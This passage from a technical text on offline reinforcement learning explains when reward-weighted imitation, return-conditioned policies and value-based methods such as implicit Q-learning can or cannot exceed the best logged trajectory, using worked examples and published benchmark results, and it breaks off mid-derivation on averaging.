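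The middle step groups the same rewards by run instead of by state. The trained policy's return is therefore the weighted mean of the logged returns, which can't exceed the best of them. The mean equals the best return only if every run with positive weight has that return.

The result limits a policy's average return but not the return of individual runs. When the data are single responses, any response missing from the log still has probability zero after reweighting. But a policy that chooses actions by state can produce whole trajectories that nobody logged, such as up-left. The proof shows that these trajectories give no net gain.

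Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) derive the same weighted mean differently in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*. They treat each logged run as if its own deterministic policy had produced it, so weighting the runs is equivalent to drawing one of these policies at the start and following it to the end. When later rewards are discounted, it follows from an older theorem that a single state-based policy has the same average return. Many offline methods stay close to the behaviour policy, so raising that policy's average return by reweighting gives them a better starting point.

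### What happens without the premises

The frequency matching fails when outcomes are random, because lucky trajectories then get high weights, as in the gambles discussed earlier. The argument also depends on two other premises that are easier to overlook.

One assumption is that the policy takes the current time step as an input. Suppose an agent has 12 steps. In the only logged run, it waits at an entrance for ten steps, goes through a door on the eleventh, and earns 1 on the twelfth for standing in the room behind. A policy that observes its location but not the time step learns to go through the door with probability 1/11 at each step it spends at the entrance. It often goes through much earlier than the logged agent did and then collects 1 on every remaining step, so its average return is about 4.5. Such a policy can therefore far exceed the best logged trajectory by stitching within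 one run, joining the beginning to the end and skipping the wait. Omitting the time step can also lower the return. If the entrance paid instead of the room, the same policy would leave too early.

The other premise is that the reward of a step depends only on the current state, action and step number. If the two-junction task gave a bonus of 10 for making both good choices, the logged runs would still earn 1 each, but the state-based policy would average 3.5, because it would get the bonus one time in four. With a penalty of 10 instead, it would average −1.5. In both cases, the reward depends on the first choice, which the middle state omits. If the state included that choice, the policy would copy one of the logged runs and earn 1 again.

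For a language model, the state is all the text so far, including the history and the time step, so two conversations with different openings never reach the same state. A model that fits the weighted data exactly therefore reproduces whole conversations in proportion to their weights, and its average reward cannot exceed that of the best conversation in the data. This holds for any reward on the whole text, additive or not. To stitch together parts of different conversations, the network would have to treat different histories as if they were alike.

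### Runs that start in different places

The proof was for a single start. It also works for several if, after weighting, each start's share of the total weight equals its share in actual use. Then p and d still agree at the first step, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The cap now applies to the average over starts, so performance from a particular start can exceed it.

Suppose the run from start A earns 1 on its first move and 0 on its second, the run from start B earns 0 and then 1, and both reach the same state after the first move. If the runs have equal weight, a policy that sees only the current state copies each run's second move half the time. It earns 1.5 on average from A, although the only logged run from A earned 1, and 0.5 on average from B. The average over both starts is 1, as follows from the proof.

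Return weights often change the mix of starts, and then even the average can exceed the cap. If B's run earns 0.2 on its first move, its return is 1.2, and weighting both runs by exp(R/0.1) gives it 88% of the weight. The policy then makes B's good second move 88% of the time, whichever start it came from, and earns 1.88 from A and 1.08 from B. If the two starts are equally common when the policy is used, it averages 1.48, which exceeds the best logged return of 1.2 because the policy usually stitches A's first move to B's second. If the trainer rescales the weights so that each start keeps half the total, the average falls to 1.1, the mean of the two logged returns.

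Hong and colleagues treat this shift as a bias to remove. A run can have a high return because it began somewhere easy, and return weighting then gives it more weight whether or not its actions were good. Their alternative, advantage weighting, predicts the return from the starting state, subtracts that prediction from the actual return, and weights the run by the exponential of the difference. In the example above, both differences are zero, so advantage weighting would give the runs equal weight and the accidental gain would disappear. That gain depended on the run from the richer start also having the better ending. If B had earned 1.2 on its first move and 0 on its second, while A earned 0 and then 1, return weighting would have given more weight to B, the run with the worse ending.

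### Keeping the best runs

The simplest way to weight trajectories is to keep the top few per cent of runs by return and imitate only those, which researchers call percentage cloning. This is the keep-or-discard filter with a threshold set by rank, so the proof applies directly. Under the premises above, the clone earns the mean return of the kept runs.

Keeping fewer runs raises that mean but gives the clone less data to learn from. A small error then takes it into situations absent from the kept runs, where it makes larger errors. In *Curriculum Offline Imitating Learning* (2021), Liu, Zhao and colleagues used the complete training history of an agent that had learned to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. They trained four clones, on the top 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the runs, and all four stayed mediocre.

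Their remedy was to train the learner in stages. At each stage, it imitates logged runs that are somewhat better than its current level and close to what it would do anyway. A run counts as close if the learner gives reasonable probability to at least 95% of the run's actions. Liu and colleagues found that imitation needs far fewer examples when the learner starts near its target. On the same walking data, the method did considerably better than percentage cloning, matching but not exceeding the best performance in the dataset.

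Soft weights can also bring a clone close to the level of the best runs when those runs are scarce. Hong and colleagues mixed a small share of expert data into data from a random policy and weighted runs by the exponential of their return. They scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 1. On the walking task with 5% expert data, the return-weighted clone scored 1.01, while the unweighted clone and a clone of the top 10% each scored 0.01. The 10% cut fails because it still includes many random runs. A clone of pure expert data scored 1.08, so the weighted clone approached the expert level but did not exceed it. With only 1% expert data, the weighted clone scored 0.02.

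### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned training, discussed earlier for a single decision, uses all the runs and chooses among them afterwards. When runs have several steps, the model predicts each logged action from the state and the reward-to-go, the part of the return earned from that step onward. At test time, the user requests a return, and the software reduces it after each step by the reward just received.

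The best-known version is the Decision Transformer. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action from a sequence of rewards-to-go, states and actions. A simpler version called RvS uses a small ordinary network instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that RvS matches the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks with far fewer parameters, and suggests that conditioning on returns therefore matters more than the architecture.

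The reweighting formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues derived for a single decision extends to every state along the way. With g for the requested reward-to-go,

π(a|s,g) = μ(a|s) × P(g|s,a) / P(g|s)

At each state, the model imitates only the logged steps from which the run went on to earn exactly g. The method weights each step together with its future, rather than the whole run, so it might seem able to stitch together parts of different runs.

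Subtracting earned reward from the requested return prevents the model from combining partial successes. In the two-junction task, both first moves in the log have a reward-to-go of 1. If the model goes up, it earns 1 and the request falls to 0, so it copies the run that earned nothing from the middle onward and goes right. If it goes down, the request stays at 1 and it goes left. Either way, it earns a total of 1. The same argument holds in any deterministic world. The model copies each action from a run that earned the requested amount from that state, so the next state also has a logged continuation that earns the remainder. The model therefore earns exactly what the user requested, and switching between runs along the way doesn't increase the total.

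The user can therefore get only returns that the log contains. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) gives an example of three logged runs with returns of 75, 80 and 81. The highest return the user can get is 81, although a combination of the runs would earn more. The paper also cites Brandfonbrener and colleagues as proving that return-conditioned policies can't outperform the behaviour policy. That is too strong, since the policy does outperform it in one of their examples described earlier. However, such a policy can't outperform the best logged trajectory in a deterministic world.

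Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show how requesting a high return can make the model choose the worse first move. Their log has two runs from the same start. The run that first moves right earns 6, and the run that first moves up earns 5, so a request for the highest return makes the model move right. But moving up earns 3 immediately and leads to a state where a better continuation earns 4 more, for a total of 7. The run that moved up earned only 5 because it chose poorly in that state, and its low return counted against its good first move.

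Return-conditioned training has an advantage over percentage cloning, which discards most of the log. It trains on every run, so what a network learns about moving around from poor runs may help it carry out good ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that the network must also learn a more complicated function, one that varies with the requested return, and this could cancel part of the benefit.

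### More data does not always help

A larger log will not necessarily contain the best route. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give one example in which it never does and another in which the log would have to be impossibly large.

The first has three states and two groups of runs, each two steps long. One group starts at s₀. Half of these runs move to s₂, where they always choose badly, and half do not move there. None of them earns anything. The other group starts at s₁ and always moves to s₂ and chooses well there, earning 1. The test begins at s₀, where the best plan is to move to s₂ and choose well. No logged run does this, and collecting more data from the same two sources will never add one that does.

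A model that learns exact frequencies has no defined output when asked for a return of 1 at s₀, because every run from s₀ earned 0. If asked for 0, it copies the runs that earned 0. The user could succeed half the time by asking for 0 at s₀ and then for 1 at s₂, but this breaks the rule of subtracting earned rewards from the request, and the user would have to know where the good choice is. Even this would fail if the model conditions on the history, because no run from s₀ chose well at s₂.

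Trajectory weights do better here because the logged runs start in different states, which is the exception noted earlier. With exponential weights and a small β, a state-based policy learns what to do at s₂ mostly from the runs that earned 1. It still moves from s₀ to s₂ only half the time, so it earns about 0.5 from s₀, although no logged run from s₀ earned anything. Dynamic programming would recover the full reward of 1.

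The second example has a single start and deterministic outcomes, and its log could in theory contain the best run. The first move selects one of two branches, and the behaviour policy picks each half the time. In the better branch, each good move earns 1, but the behaviour policy makes a good move only 10% of the time. In the worse branch, each good move earns 0.5, and the behaviour policy makes a good move 50% of the time. In both branches, a run earns nothing more after its first bad move.

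A run can reach a return of 3 through three good moves in the better branch, with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, or six in the worse branch, with a probability of about 1 in 64. Asking for a return of 3 favours the worse branch by about 16 to 1, and other modest targets also favour it. With H steps, only a target above H/2 reliably selects the better branch, because the worse one can't return that much. Runs with such high returns have a probability of at most 10^(−H/2), which is one in ten billion for 20 steps.

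In a log of a million 20-step runs, the best run would almost certainly come from the worse branch, with a return of around 9, while perfect play in the better branch earns 19. With unlimited data, sharp exponential weights would eventually favour the better branch, but they can't add weight to runs that aren't in the log. Dynamic programming only needs evidence that the good move in the better branch earns 1 and can be repeated, and the log has ample evidence of this because about 50,000 runs make that move at least once.

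Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive error bounds for return-conditioned training and dynamic programming. The bound for return-conditioned training depends on the share of runs with the requested return, which can fall exponentially with the number of steps. The bound for dynamic programming depends instead on how well the log covers the individual actions the best policy takes. It also requires stronger assumptions about how accurately the model can represent values, and these are harder to check.

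### Tests with neural networks

A real network does not store exact frequencies, so it might output sensible actions for a request that no logged run fulfilled. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on a task in which a point moves around a plane and earns reward at a goal. They compared percentage cloning, RvS and the Decision Transformer with IQL and TD3+BC, two methods that learn values by dynamic programming.

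In the stitch-easy dataset, some runs go upwards from the test's starting area, and others begin on the left and head for the goal. A wall limits the possible paths. RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods and better than percentage cloning. The Decision Transformer failed completely. It conditions on the history, and in the log every history that began in the starting area continued to the top of the map. Stitch-hard adds runs that go right from the starting area. Going right became the most common first move, and RvS then failed too, doing no better than percentage cloning. Among the value-based methods, only TD3+BC is reported to have had trouble.

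Their explanation is that requesting a high return never caused the stitching. On stitch-easy, RvS followed the usual behaviour out of the starting area until it reached states where other runs had found the goal. Those other runs started elsewhere, so this is again the case in which a state-based policy can combine the opening of one run with the ending of another. In stitch-hard, the extra runs meant that the usual first move was no longer the right one.

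Another set of tests varied how often good returns appear in the log. The data were 100 random walks of 400 steps that drifted towards the top right, with the goal in the centre.

| Reward | Return-conditioned methods | Value-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in the goal, −1 in a ring around it | Never achieved a positive return | Not limited by the rarity of positive returns, though TD3+BC could be unstable |
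| 1 in the goal, 0 elsewhere | Had difficulty, but less | As above |
| Rises gradually towards the goal | Did well, but less well than IQL | As above |

The ring is larger than the goal, so a random walk that reached the goal usually lost more reward on the way than it gained there. Its return was low even though the walk contained the information the learner needed.

On public benchmarks, the gap was widest in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. The logged behaviour is highly varied, and success often requires combining parts of several runs. IQL and TD3+BC clearly beat the return-conditioned and cloning methods, and return-conditioning could fail badly in the larger mazes. The ranking changed on a robotic hand task with only 25 human demonstrations. TD3+BC was unstable, IQL did about as well as RvS, and the Decision Transformer did best. With 5,000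 expert runs of the same task, the value-based methods recovered.

These comparisons used three random seeds and reported each method's score at the best of several settings tried in the environment. A strictly offline user could not choose settings that way, so the scores are probably somewhat too high for all the methods.

Hong and colleagues also trained clones on AntMaze, with different trajectory weights. The scores are on their scale from random (0) to expert (1).

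| Maze and dataset | No weights | Top 10% | Advantage weights | Return weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Small, diverse | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Medium, play | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Medium, diverse | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Large, play | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Large, diverse | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Weighting helped a great deal in the medium and large mazes, where plain cloning almost never succeeded, but even the best clone there scored below 0.3. Return weights did better than advantage weights on all six datasets. This may be because the mix of starting states shifted, or because the methods differed in how strongly they concentrated on successful runs. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

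Results from Kim and colleagues help check whether the data or the method sets the limit. They trained a Decision Transformer and a policy that picks the action with the highest learned value on the same logs from three simulated robots. On logs recorded while an agent was still learning, the Decision Transformer scored 36.6, 82.7 and 66.6, and the value-based policy scored 52.8, 92.1 and 91.2. The logs therefore contained useful information that return-conditioning had missed, although the scores alone don't prove that stitching made the difference. On expert logs, the Decision Transformer scored between 91 and 110, while the value-based policy scored below 2 on all three robots.

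## What step-level weights and learned values add

In the two-junction task, trajectory weighting can't average more than 1, because each run's good move has the same weight as its bad one. Step-level weighting gives every action its own weight. The simplest choice is the reward-to-go, which counts only the reward the run earns from that action onward.

Up and down both have a reward-to-go of 1 in the log, so the model still picks between them at random. But in the middle state, left has a reward-to-go of 1 and right has 0, so with w = r the model always goes left there. It earns ½ + 1 = 1.5 on average, although neither logged run earned more than 1.

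If "best behaviour" means the best logged trajectory, offline reward-weighted imitation therefore cannot exceed it when the weights are on single responses or whole trajectories, under the premises already given. It can exceed it when the weights are on individual steps.

With an exact fit, step-level weights can combine recorded actions in any way, but like the earlier weights, they can't add new actions. They can therefore do no better than the best policy supported by the data, which earns 2 in the two-junction task.

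### Four ways to credit an action

Reward-to-go undervalues going up. The only run that went up turned right afterwards, so going up gets no credit for leading to a state where another run did better. A value function can supply that credit by averaging both runs' returns from the middle state. The average is 0.5, so going up is worth 1.5 and going down is worth 0.5. Dynamic programming uses the best recorded action in the middle state instead of the average, which makes going up worth 2 and going down worth 1.

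| Credit for an action | Up | Down | Return, w = r | Return, sharpest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the whole run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward-to-go | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reward plus average value of the next state | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Reward plus best value of the next state | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 2 |

Linear weights earn less in the last row than in the row above because they depend on ratios, and 2 to 1 is a smaller ratio than 1.5 to 0.5. Sharp weights remove this difference.

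In the example with 20 coin tosses, step-level credit mainly reduces noise. Linear weights on the return gave 10.5, while linear weights on the reward-to-go give 11.8 because an action's weight no longer depends on luck in earlier decisions. At the last decision, the reward-to-go is that decision's reward, so the model always chooses correctly. At the first decision, it is the whole return, so the model chooses no better than before.

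With the sharpest weights, the model copies at each step only the runs that did best from that step onward. From 1,000 runs this yields about 18.9 on average, compared with 17 for copying the best whole run. Averaging the rewards-to-go over the roughly 500 examples of each option before comparing the options gives 20, because the better option then has the higher average at every step.

### One step of improvement

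Linear reward-to-go weights have an exact solution. Let Q^μ(s,a) be the average reward-to-go after taking action a in state s and then following the behaviour policy, and let V^μ(s) be the average of Q^μ over the actions that μ takes in s. A noisy reward-to-go enters the linear objective only through its mean, so the formula for single responses applies in every state:

π₁(a|s) = μ(a|s) Q^μ(s,a) / V^μ(s)

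If the new policy acts once in state s and the old policy μ takes over afterwards, the expected return from s is V^μ plus the variance of Q^μ across actions divided by V^μ. The added term is the same gain that linear weights gave for a single response. Štrupl and colleagues prove that using the new policy at every later step as well cannot lower the value of any state, and that a state's value strictly rises if the actions μ takes there differ in Q^μ. Their theorem covers random outcomes but requires positive rewards, exact values and a policy that can take any form.

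The formula's weakness is that Q^μ measures the expected return if the old behaviour continues afterwards. Suppose a safe option ends the task with a reward of 0.6. The alternative gives no immediate reward but leads to a second choice, between one action with reward 1 and another with reward 0. If μ makes both choices at random, the alternative has a Q^μ of 0.5. With sharp weights, the new policy takes the safe option and gets 0.6, although about a quarter of the logged runs got 1.

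A method that can stitch may therefore do worse than the best logged trajectory. In this example, the crude filter on whole trajectories, which keeps only the runs that earned 1, would have earned 1. Even the linear formula does better than its sharp counterpart. It takes the alternative 45% of the time and then always makes the good second choice, averaging 0.78.

In *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) describe the same failure in a maze. After one step of improvement, an agent may turn towards a mediocre reward instead of the goal, because the behaviour policy usually did badly on the way to the goal. They conclude that one step of improvement can stitch segments together, but often stitches the wrong ones.

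The value of 0.5 would be correct if the outcome after the alternative depended on a coin toss in the environment rather than a choice by μ. In both cases, a policy trained with sharp weights on the raw reward-to-go takes the alternative, because some runs that took it earned 1, while a policy trained with sharp weights on Q^μ rejects it. Choosing correctly in both cases requires distinguishing outcomes the agent can control from those left to chance.

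### Repeated backups and implicit Q-learning

Dynamic programming makes that separation with two rules:

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) among the actions recorded in s

Q(s,a) = the average of r + V(s′) over the recorded outcomes of a in s

Here s′ is the next state. The maximum is taken over the available choices and the average over chance outcomes. In the example, the second state has a value of 1, so the alternative is worth 1 and is better than the safe option. If the second step is a coin toss, the second state's value is 0.5 and the safe option is better.

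Each application of the rules, called a backup, carries information one step backwards. In a small task, the learner can work back from the last step in a single pass. In a large task, a neural network estimates the values and updates them many times, each time using its own estimates for the next states as targets.

Taking the maximum can overestimate values when the network can assign a value to any action, recorded or not. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5. The next backup copies this excess into the value of the previous state, where another maximum can add to it. A learner that collects its own data would try the overrated action and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot.

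Implicit Q-learning, the IQL of the earlier comparisons, avoids asking about unrecorded actions. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, write it as two losses on logged data:

loss for Q: (r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))²

loss for V: |τ − 1(x < 0)| x², where x = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The term 1(x < 0) equals 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an action whose value lies above V counts nine times as much in fitting V as one equally far below it. With τ = 0.5, the two count equally and V is the average value of the logged actions. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action logged in that state.

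In the example above, the second state has actions worth 1 and 0 in equal numbers, so V settles at τ. The learner values the alternative at τ and prefers it to the safe option once τ exceeds 0.6. If the behaviour policy had made the good second choice only 10% of the time, τ would have to exceed about 0.93. Lucky outcomes don't inflate the result in the same way, because Q is trained with an ordinary squared error, which averages over outcomes. The drawback of a high τ is that V then depends on a few high estimates of Q, some of which are high by mistake.

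### Turning values into a policy

A value function ranks actions, but the agent still needs a policy. Advantage-weighted regression obtains one by returning to weighted imitation, with a learned weight on each logged step:

maximise Σ exp(α(Q(s,a) − V(s))) log π(a|s)

The difference Q − V is the advantage, the amount by which an action's value exceeds the typical value of its state. The constant α corresponds to 1/β in the earlier exponential weights. The exact solution is π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) exp(αQ(s,a)). V cancels because it is the same for every action in a state, so it matters only when the network can't fit every state and fits some at the expense of others. If the learned values in the example are 1 for the alternative and 0.6 for the safe option, the policy with α = 10 chooses the alternative 98% of the time.

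So reward-weighted imitation is still used as the last step of a value-based method. Its solution multiplies μ, so it still gives zero probability to actions outside μ's support. Another option is to train an ordinary clone, sample several actions from it and take the one with the highest Q, which keeps the choice within the clone's support.

When actions are continuous, such as motor forces, gradient-based extraction can instead compute how Q changes with the action and adjust the policy to increase Q. DDPG+BC does this with an added cloning term that keeps the policy near the logged actions, but it can still settle on actions that nobody logged. If the logged throttle settings ranged from 0 to 0.5 and higher settings earned more, the gradient at 0.5 points towards 0.6. The log doesn't show whether 0.6 is better still or stalls the engine.

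Park and colleagues compared these three extraction methods in eight simulated environments and 7,744 training runs. They trained the value function separately from the policy so that several extraction methods could use the same one, and they varied the amount of data used to train each. DDPG+BC almost always did best, followed by choosing among candidates, and advantage-weighted regression was often far behind. The extraction method generally mattered more than the value-learning method. The main exception was a large maze with sparse rewards and long runs, where learning the values was the harder part.

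They give three explanations for the weak results of weighted imitation:

- Its actions stay within the range that logged actions span, while gradient-based extraction can continue uphill beyond them.
- Exponential weights shrink the effective sample, as they did for single responses. On a small maze dataset, Park and colleagues found that weighted imitation with α = 3 overfitted severely.
- Every weight is positive. If each logged state occurs only once, a sufficiently flexible network can make every logged action likely, good or bad, and the method falls back to plain imitation.

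The third point shows that the exact solution assumes the data contains more than one action for each state. Weights change a policy by shifting probability between actions in the same state. If a state has only one recorded action, that action gets all the probability, whatever its weight. In continuous control, weighted imitation therefore depends on the network treating nearby states as similar enough for the weights to shift probability between their actions.

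Park and colleagues advise against using advantage-weighted regression at all, which seems too strong. In later tests with implicit Q-learning values, Choi, Cho and Hong found a setting where advantage-weighted policies kept high returns on expert data for two simulated robots, while gradient-based policies failed (*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, 2026). They caution that the same nominal setting doesn't move the two kinds of policy equally far. Still, the result fits the support limit. Expert logs contain few alternatives to the expert's actions, so the learned values away from those actions are mostly guesses.

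Keeping a policy close to the log can also be too cautious. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* that when poor runs dominate a dataset, leading value-based methods barely exceed its average return. These methods penalise departures from all logged actions, including the bad ones. Hong and colleagues learn a weight for each logged step so that the weighted data resemble the log of a better policy, then apply the penalty with those weights. This improved results on 72 imbalanced datasets. Reward weighting can therefore complement value learning by determining which part of the log the policy has to stay near.

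### Whether one step is enough

Repeated backups often do worse than one step of improvement on standard benchmarks, although in principle they should do at least as well. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) estimated Q^μ once and improved the policy once. They tried three ways of improving it, including exponential advantage weights, on 16 simulated-robot datasets. On ten of them, at least one of the three beat the best published score among several iterative methods, which alternate between estimating the current policy's values and improving the policy.

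A second test used the same penalised improvement step throughout to control for differences in implementation. The next table compares one step, several steps with full training at each, and continuous alternation between small updates. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Robot and data | Plain imitation | One step | Several steps | Continuous alternation |
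|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker, medium | 70.2 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 49.8 | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Cheetah, random | 2.2 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker, random | 0.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 2.6 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

A single policy improvement step does better than repeated steps on all the medium datasets, but worse on two of the three random ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of error. As the policy moves away from μ, fewer logged steps match what it would do, so its estimated values become less accurate. Each improvement step also favours actions whose values are overestimated, and the next round of value learning spreads the overestimates to other states. A single step avoids both problems because it uses value estimates for μ, whose actions and rewards are in the log. They expect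 repeated steps to help when the dataset is large and covers many actions, and a single step to be better when the behaviour policy is already fairly good and coverage is narrow.

These benchmarks also require little stitching. Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine point out that the locomotion logs contain some complete runs that perform well, so a method can do fairly well by finding and copying them. On the AntMaze tasks, which often require stitching, one-step methods perform poorly and full backups keep their advantage.

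A theoretical comparison explains why broad coverage matters. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, measure coverage by C*. This is the largest factor by which the best policy uses any state-action pair more often than the log does. If S is the number of states, H the length of the task, N the number of logged steps and 1 the highest possible return, their upper bounds on the shortfall from the best policy are, apart from constants and logarithms:

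plain imitation: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

cautious value learning: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

The cautious method subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely logged actions before it runs dynamic programming. Its bound falls to zero as data accumulate if C* is finite. The first term of the imitation bound doesn't depend on N, because more data only makes the copy of μ more accurate.

C* is calculated from single steps rather than whole runs. In the example with 20 coin tosses, the better of the two recorded options makes up half the log at every decision, so C* is 2 for the best policy that uses only recorded options. Comparing whole runs would give 2²⁰, or about a million. This difference is the statistical advantage of stitching. C* is infinite for the example's true optimum, which uses an option that never appears in the log.

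If the data come from a perfect expert, C* is 1 and the advantage disappears. Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that no offline method can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than SH/N in that case, and plain imitation already achieves this bound up to logarithmic factors. Value learning can still help if the task has a favourable structure, such as having only a few states that require a precise action. On seven Atari games with expert data, a value-based method clearly beat plain imitation, but only after careful tuning. A single step of improvement was sensitive to its settings and brought no significant gain.

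Choi and colleagues start from TD3+BC, which trains a policy to increase learned values while penalising its distance from the logged actions. They train a chain of up to four policies, each held close to the one before it, and deploy the last, instead of training one policy with a weak penalty. They tested this on nine locomotion datasets with four random seeds and a range of total step sizes T. A larger T allows more movement away from the data.

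| Total step size T | TD3+BC | Chain of four |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

TD3+BC performs best at T = 1.5, and the middle range begins just above that, so the 38-point gap partly reflects where the boundary lies. The chain's clearest advantage is that it works across a wider range of settings, which is valuable offline because nobody can test each setting in the environment.

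The reason for the gain is less clear. When Choi and colleagues held each later policy near its predecessor, as in the original chain, the average score was only 0.73 points lower than when they held the later policies near the first one. The benefit may come partly from the first policy, which takes a quarter of the total step and supplies the actions for the value targets. It stays closer to the recorded actions than the corresponding TD3+BC policy, but Choi and colleagues did not establish that the values learned with it are more accurate.

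### When only the whole run has a score

Many logs record only a final score for each run, not the step-level rewards that step-level credit seems to require. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) ask what a learner can do with such logs. If the score is the sum of hidden step rewards plus noise, the learner can estimate the step rewards by regression, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts that show only totals. It can then run dynamic programming on the estimates.

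A cap at the best logged trajectory therefore comes from weighting whole runs, not from having only whole-run scores. In the example with 20 coin tosses, the returns alone are enough to infer that one option is worth 1 more than the other at each decision. The two runs in the two-junction log are too few for this. Both have a return of 1, which is equally consistent with up-left being worth 2 or 0.

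Ren and Xie prove that their method needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs to come within ε of the best policy when coverage is good, and that no method can do better in general. With step rewards, the known lower bound is of order H³/ε². Learning without step rewards therefore takes roughly H times as many runs, even in a deterministic task with two actions per step. Comparisons between pairs of runs, such as a person's choice between two conversations, work almost as well as scores.

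The result depends on a run's score being the sum of its step rewards. If a run earns 1 only when all H steps succeed, the number of runs that any offline learner needs can grow as 2^H, which is about a million for 20 steps. Nearly every logged run then fails, and the learner can't tell from a failure which step caused it. A record of which steps succeeded would make the same task easy. Ren and Xie identify a class of non-additive scores for which learning stays efficient, but a proof that fails if any line is wrong is closer to the hard case.

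### When logged runs never meet

When states are continuous, two runs almost never pass through exactly the same one, so stitching depends on the network treating nearby states as the same. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) found that stitching often fails for robot arms unless the data cover an impractically large share of the possible states.

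The training data combined a small set of expert demonstrations, all from a narrow range of starting positions, with easily collected recordings of people moving the objects around without a goal. Expert steps received a reward of 1 and all others 0, so a high value meant the robot could get back to a situation the expert had handled. The tests used a much wider range of starting positions. In a simulated assembly task, plain imitation of the expert succeeded 14.7% of the time. IDQL, which learns values as implicit Q-learning does and chooses among actions sampled from a cloned policy, succeeded 16.3% of the time. In a real-world task with a lampshade, plain imitation succeeded 17.5% of the time and IDQL 10%.

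Huang and colleagues trace the failure to extraction. The learned values were fairly accurate near the data and often pointed to a better action, but the clone fitted its data so tightly that it rarely produced that action. Their remedy, RISE, broadens the range of actions the clone produces in two ways. It penalises policies that change abruptly between similar states and copies actions between states whose camera images look alike. Success rose to 70.7% in the assembly task and 82.5% with the lampshade. In a simulated threading task, which needs precision, it rose only from 17.3% for plain imitation to 22.7%.

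RISE assumes that an action recorded in one state is also reasonable in similar states, which extends the support beyond the state-action pairs in the log. Huang and colleagues warn that the user has to know which parts of a task can tolerate less precision.

Park and colleagues found a related problem with unfamiliar states. They took policies trained by implicit Q-learning on six tasks, continued training them on new experience, and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many of the tasks, the error fell on the states the policy visited but stayed flat on logged states. On the logged states, the offline policies had apparently learned about as much as they could. Park and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data with broad coverage, even if the recorded actions are worse. They also show that adjusting each action at run time to increase its learned value, without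 further training, improves results on many tasks.

### Values for text

Language is an extreme case because the state is the whole text so far, so two answers that differ at one token never reach the same state again. The logged answers to a prompt therefore form a tree, and every path from the prompt to an end is one of those answers. Even when each token is treated as an action, dynamic programming over this tree can't find an answer better than the best logged one.

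Reward-to-go adds nothing either if the only score comes at the end, because the reward-to-go at every token then equals the score of the whole answer. The two differ in conversations with ratings along the way, but most of the later states in the log still have only one recorded continuation. As in continuous control, a weight has no effect when a state has only one recorded action. A model that fits text exactly therefore still cannot exceed the best logged response, even with step-level weights and perfect values.

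Values can still make learning more efficient. If many logged answers begin the same way, their average score is a less noisy measure of how promising that beginning was than any single score. For some agents, different sequences of clicks can also lead to the same screen, so the tree is not the right description. A value that depends only on the screen can then join the start of one session to the end of another, provided the screen shows everything that matters.

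Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) applies the two losses of implicit Q-learning to text, treating tokens as actions. A transformer learns Q and V at each position, and during generation ILQL multiplies each token's probability under μ by an exponential of its advantage. The solution of advantage-weighted regression has the same form, but ILQL makes the adjustment during generation rather than training. Q-SFT stores value estimates in the token probabilities, so it can use a weighted version of ordinary fine-tuning and doesn't need a separate value output.

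Gradient-based extraction doesn't transfer directly to text, because a model can't move a small distance from one word towards another.

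## When a trained network does better than the data it copied

The proofs of the ceiling assume that the model fits the weighted data exactly and then samples from what it has learned. In practice, this assumption fails in three ways. Some networks can output only one action per state, so they average the logged actions. Users often run a model at a low temperature, which makes it give its most probable answer more often than that answer appears in the data. Every network also treats some different states or prompts as alike. Each of these departures can help the model beat a different benchmark, but each can also make the model worse.

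### Averaging

Suppose the log for some state holds two actions, −1 and +1, in equal numbers, and action a earns 1 − a². Both logged actions earn 0. A common kind of robot controller is a network that outputs one number per motor and trains by squared error. With reward weights wᵢ, it looks for the output m that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ (aᵢ − m)²

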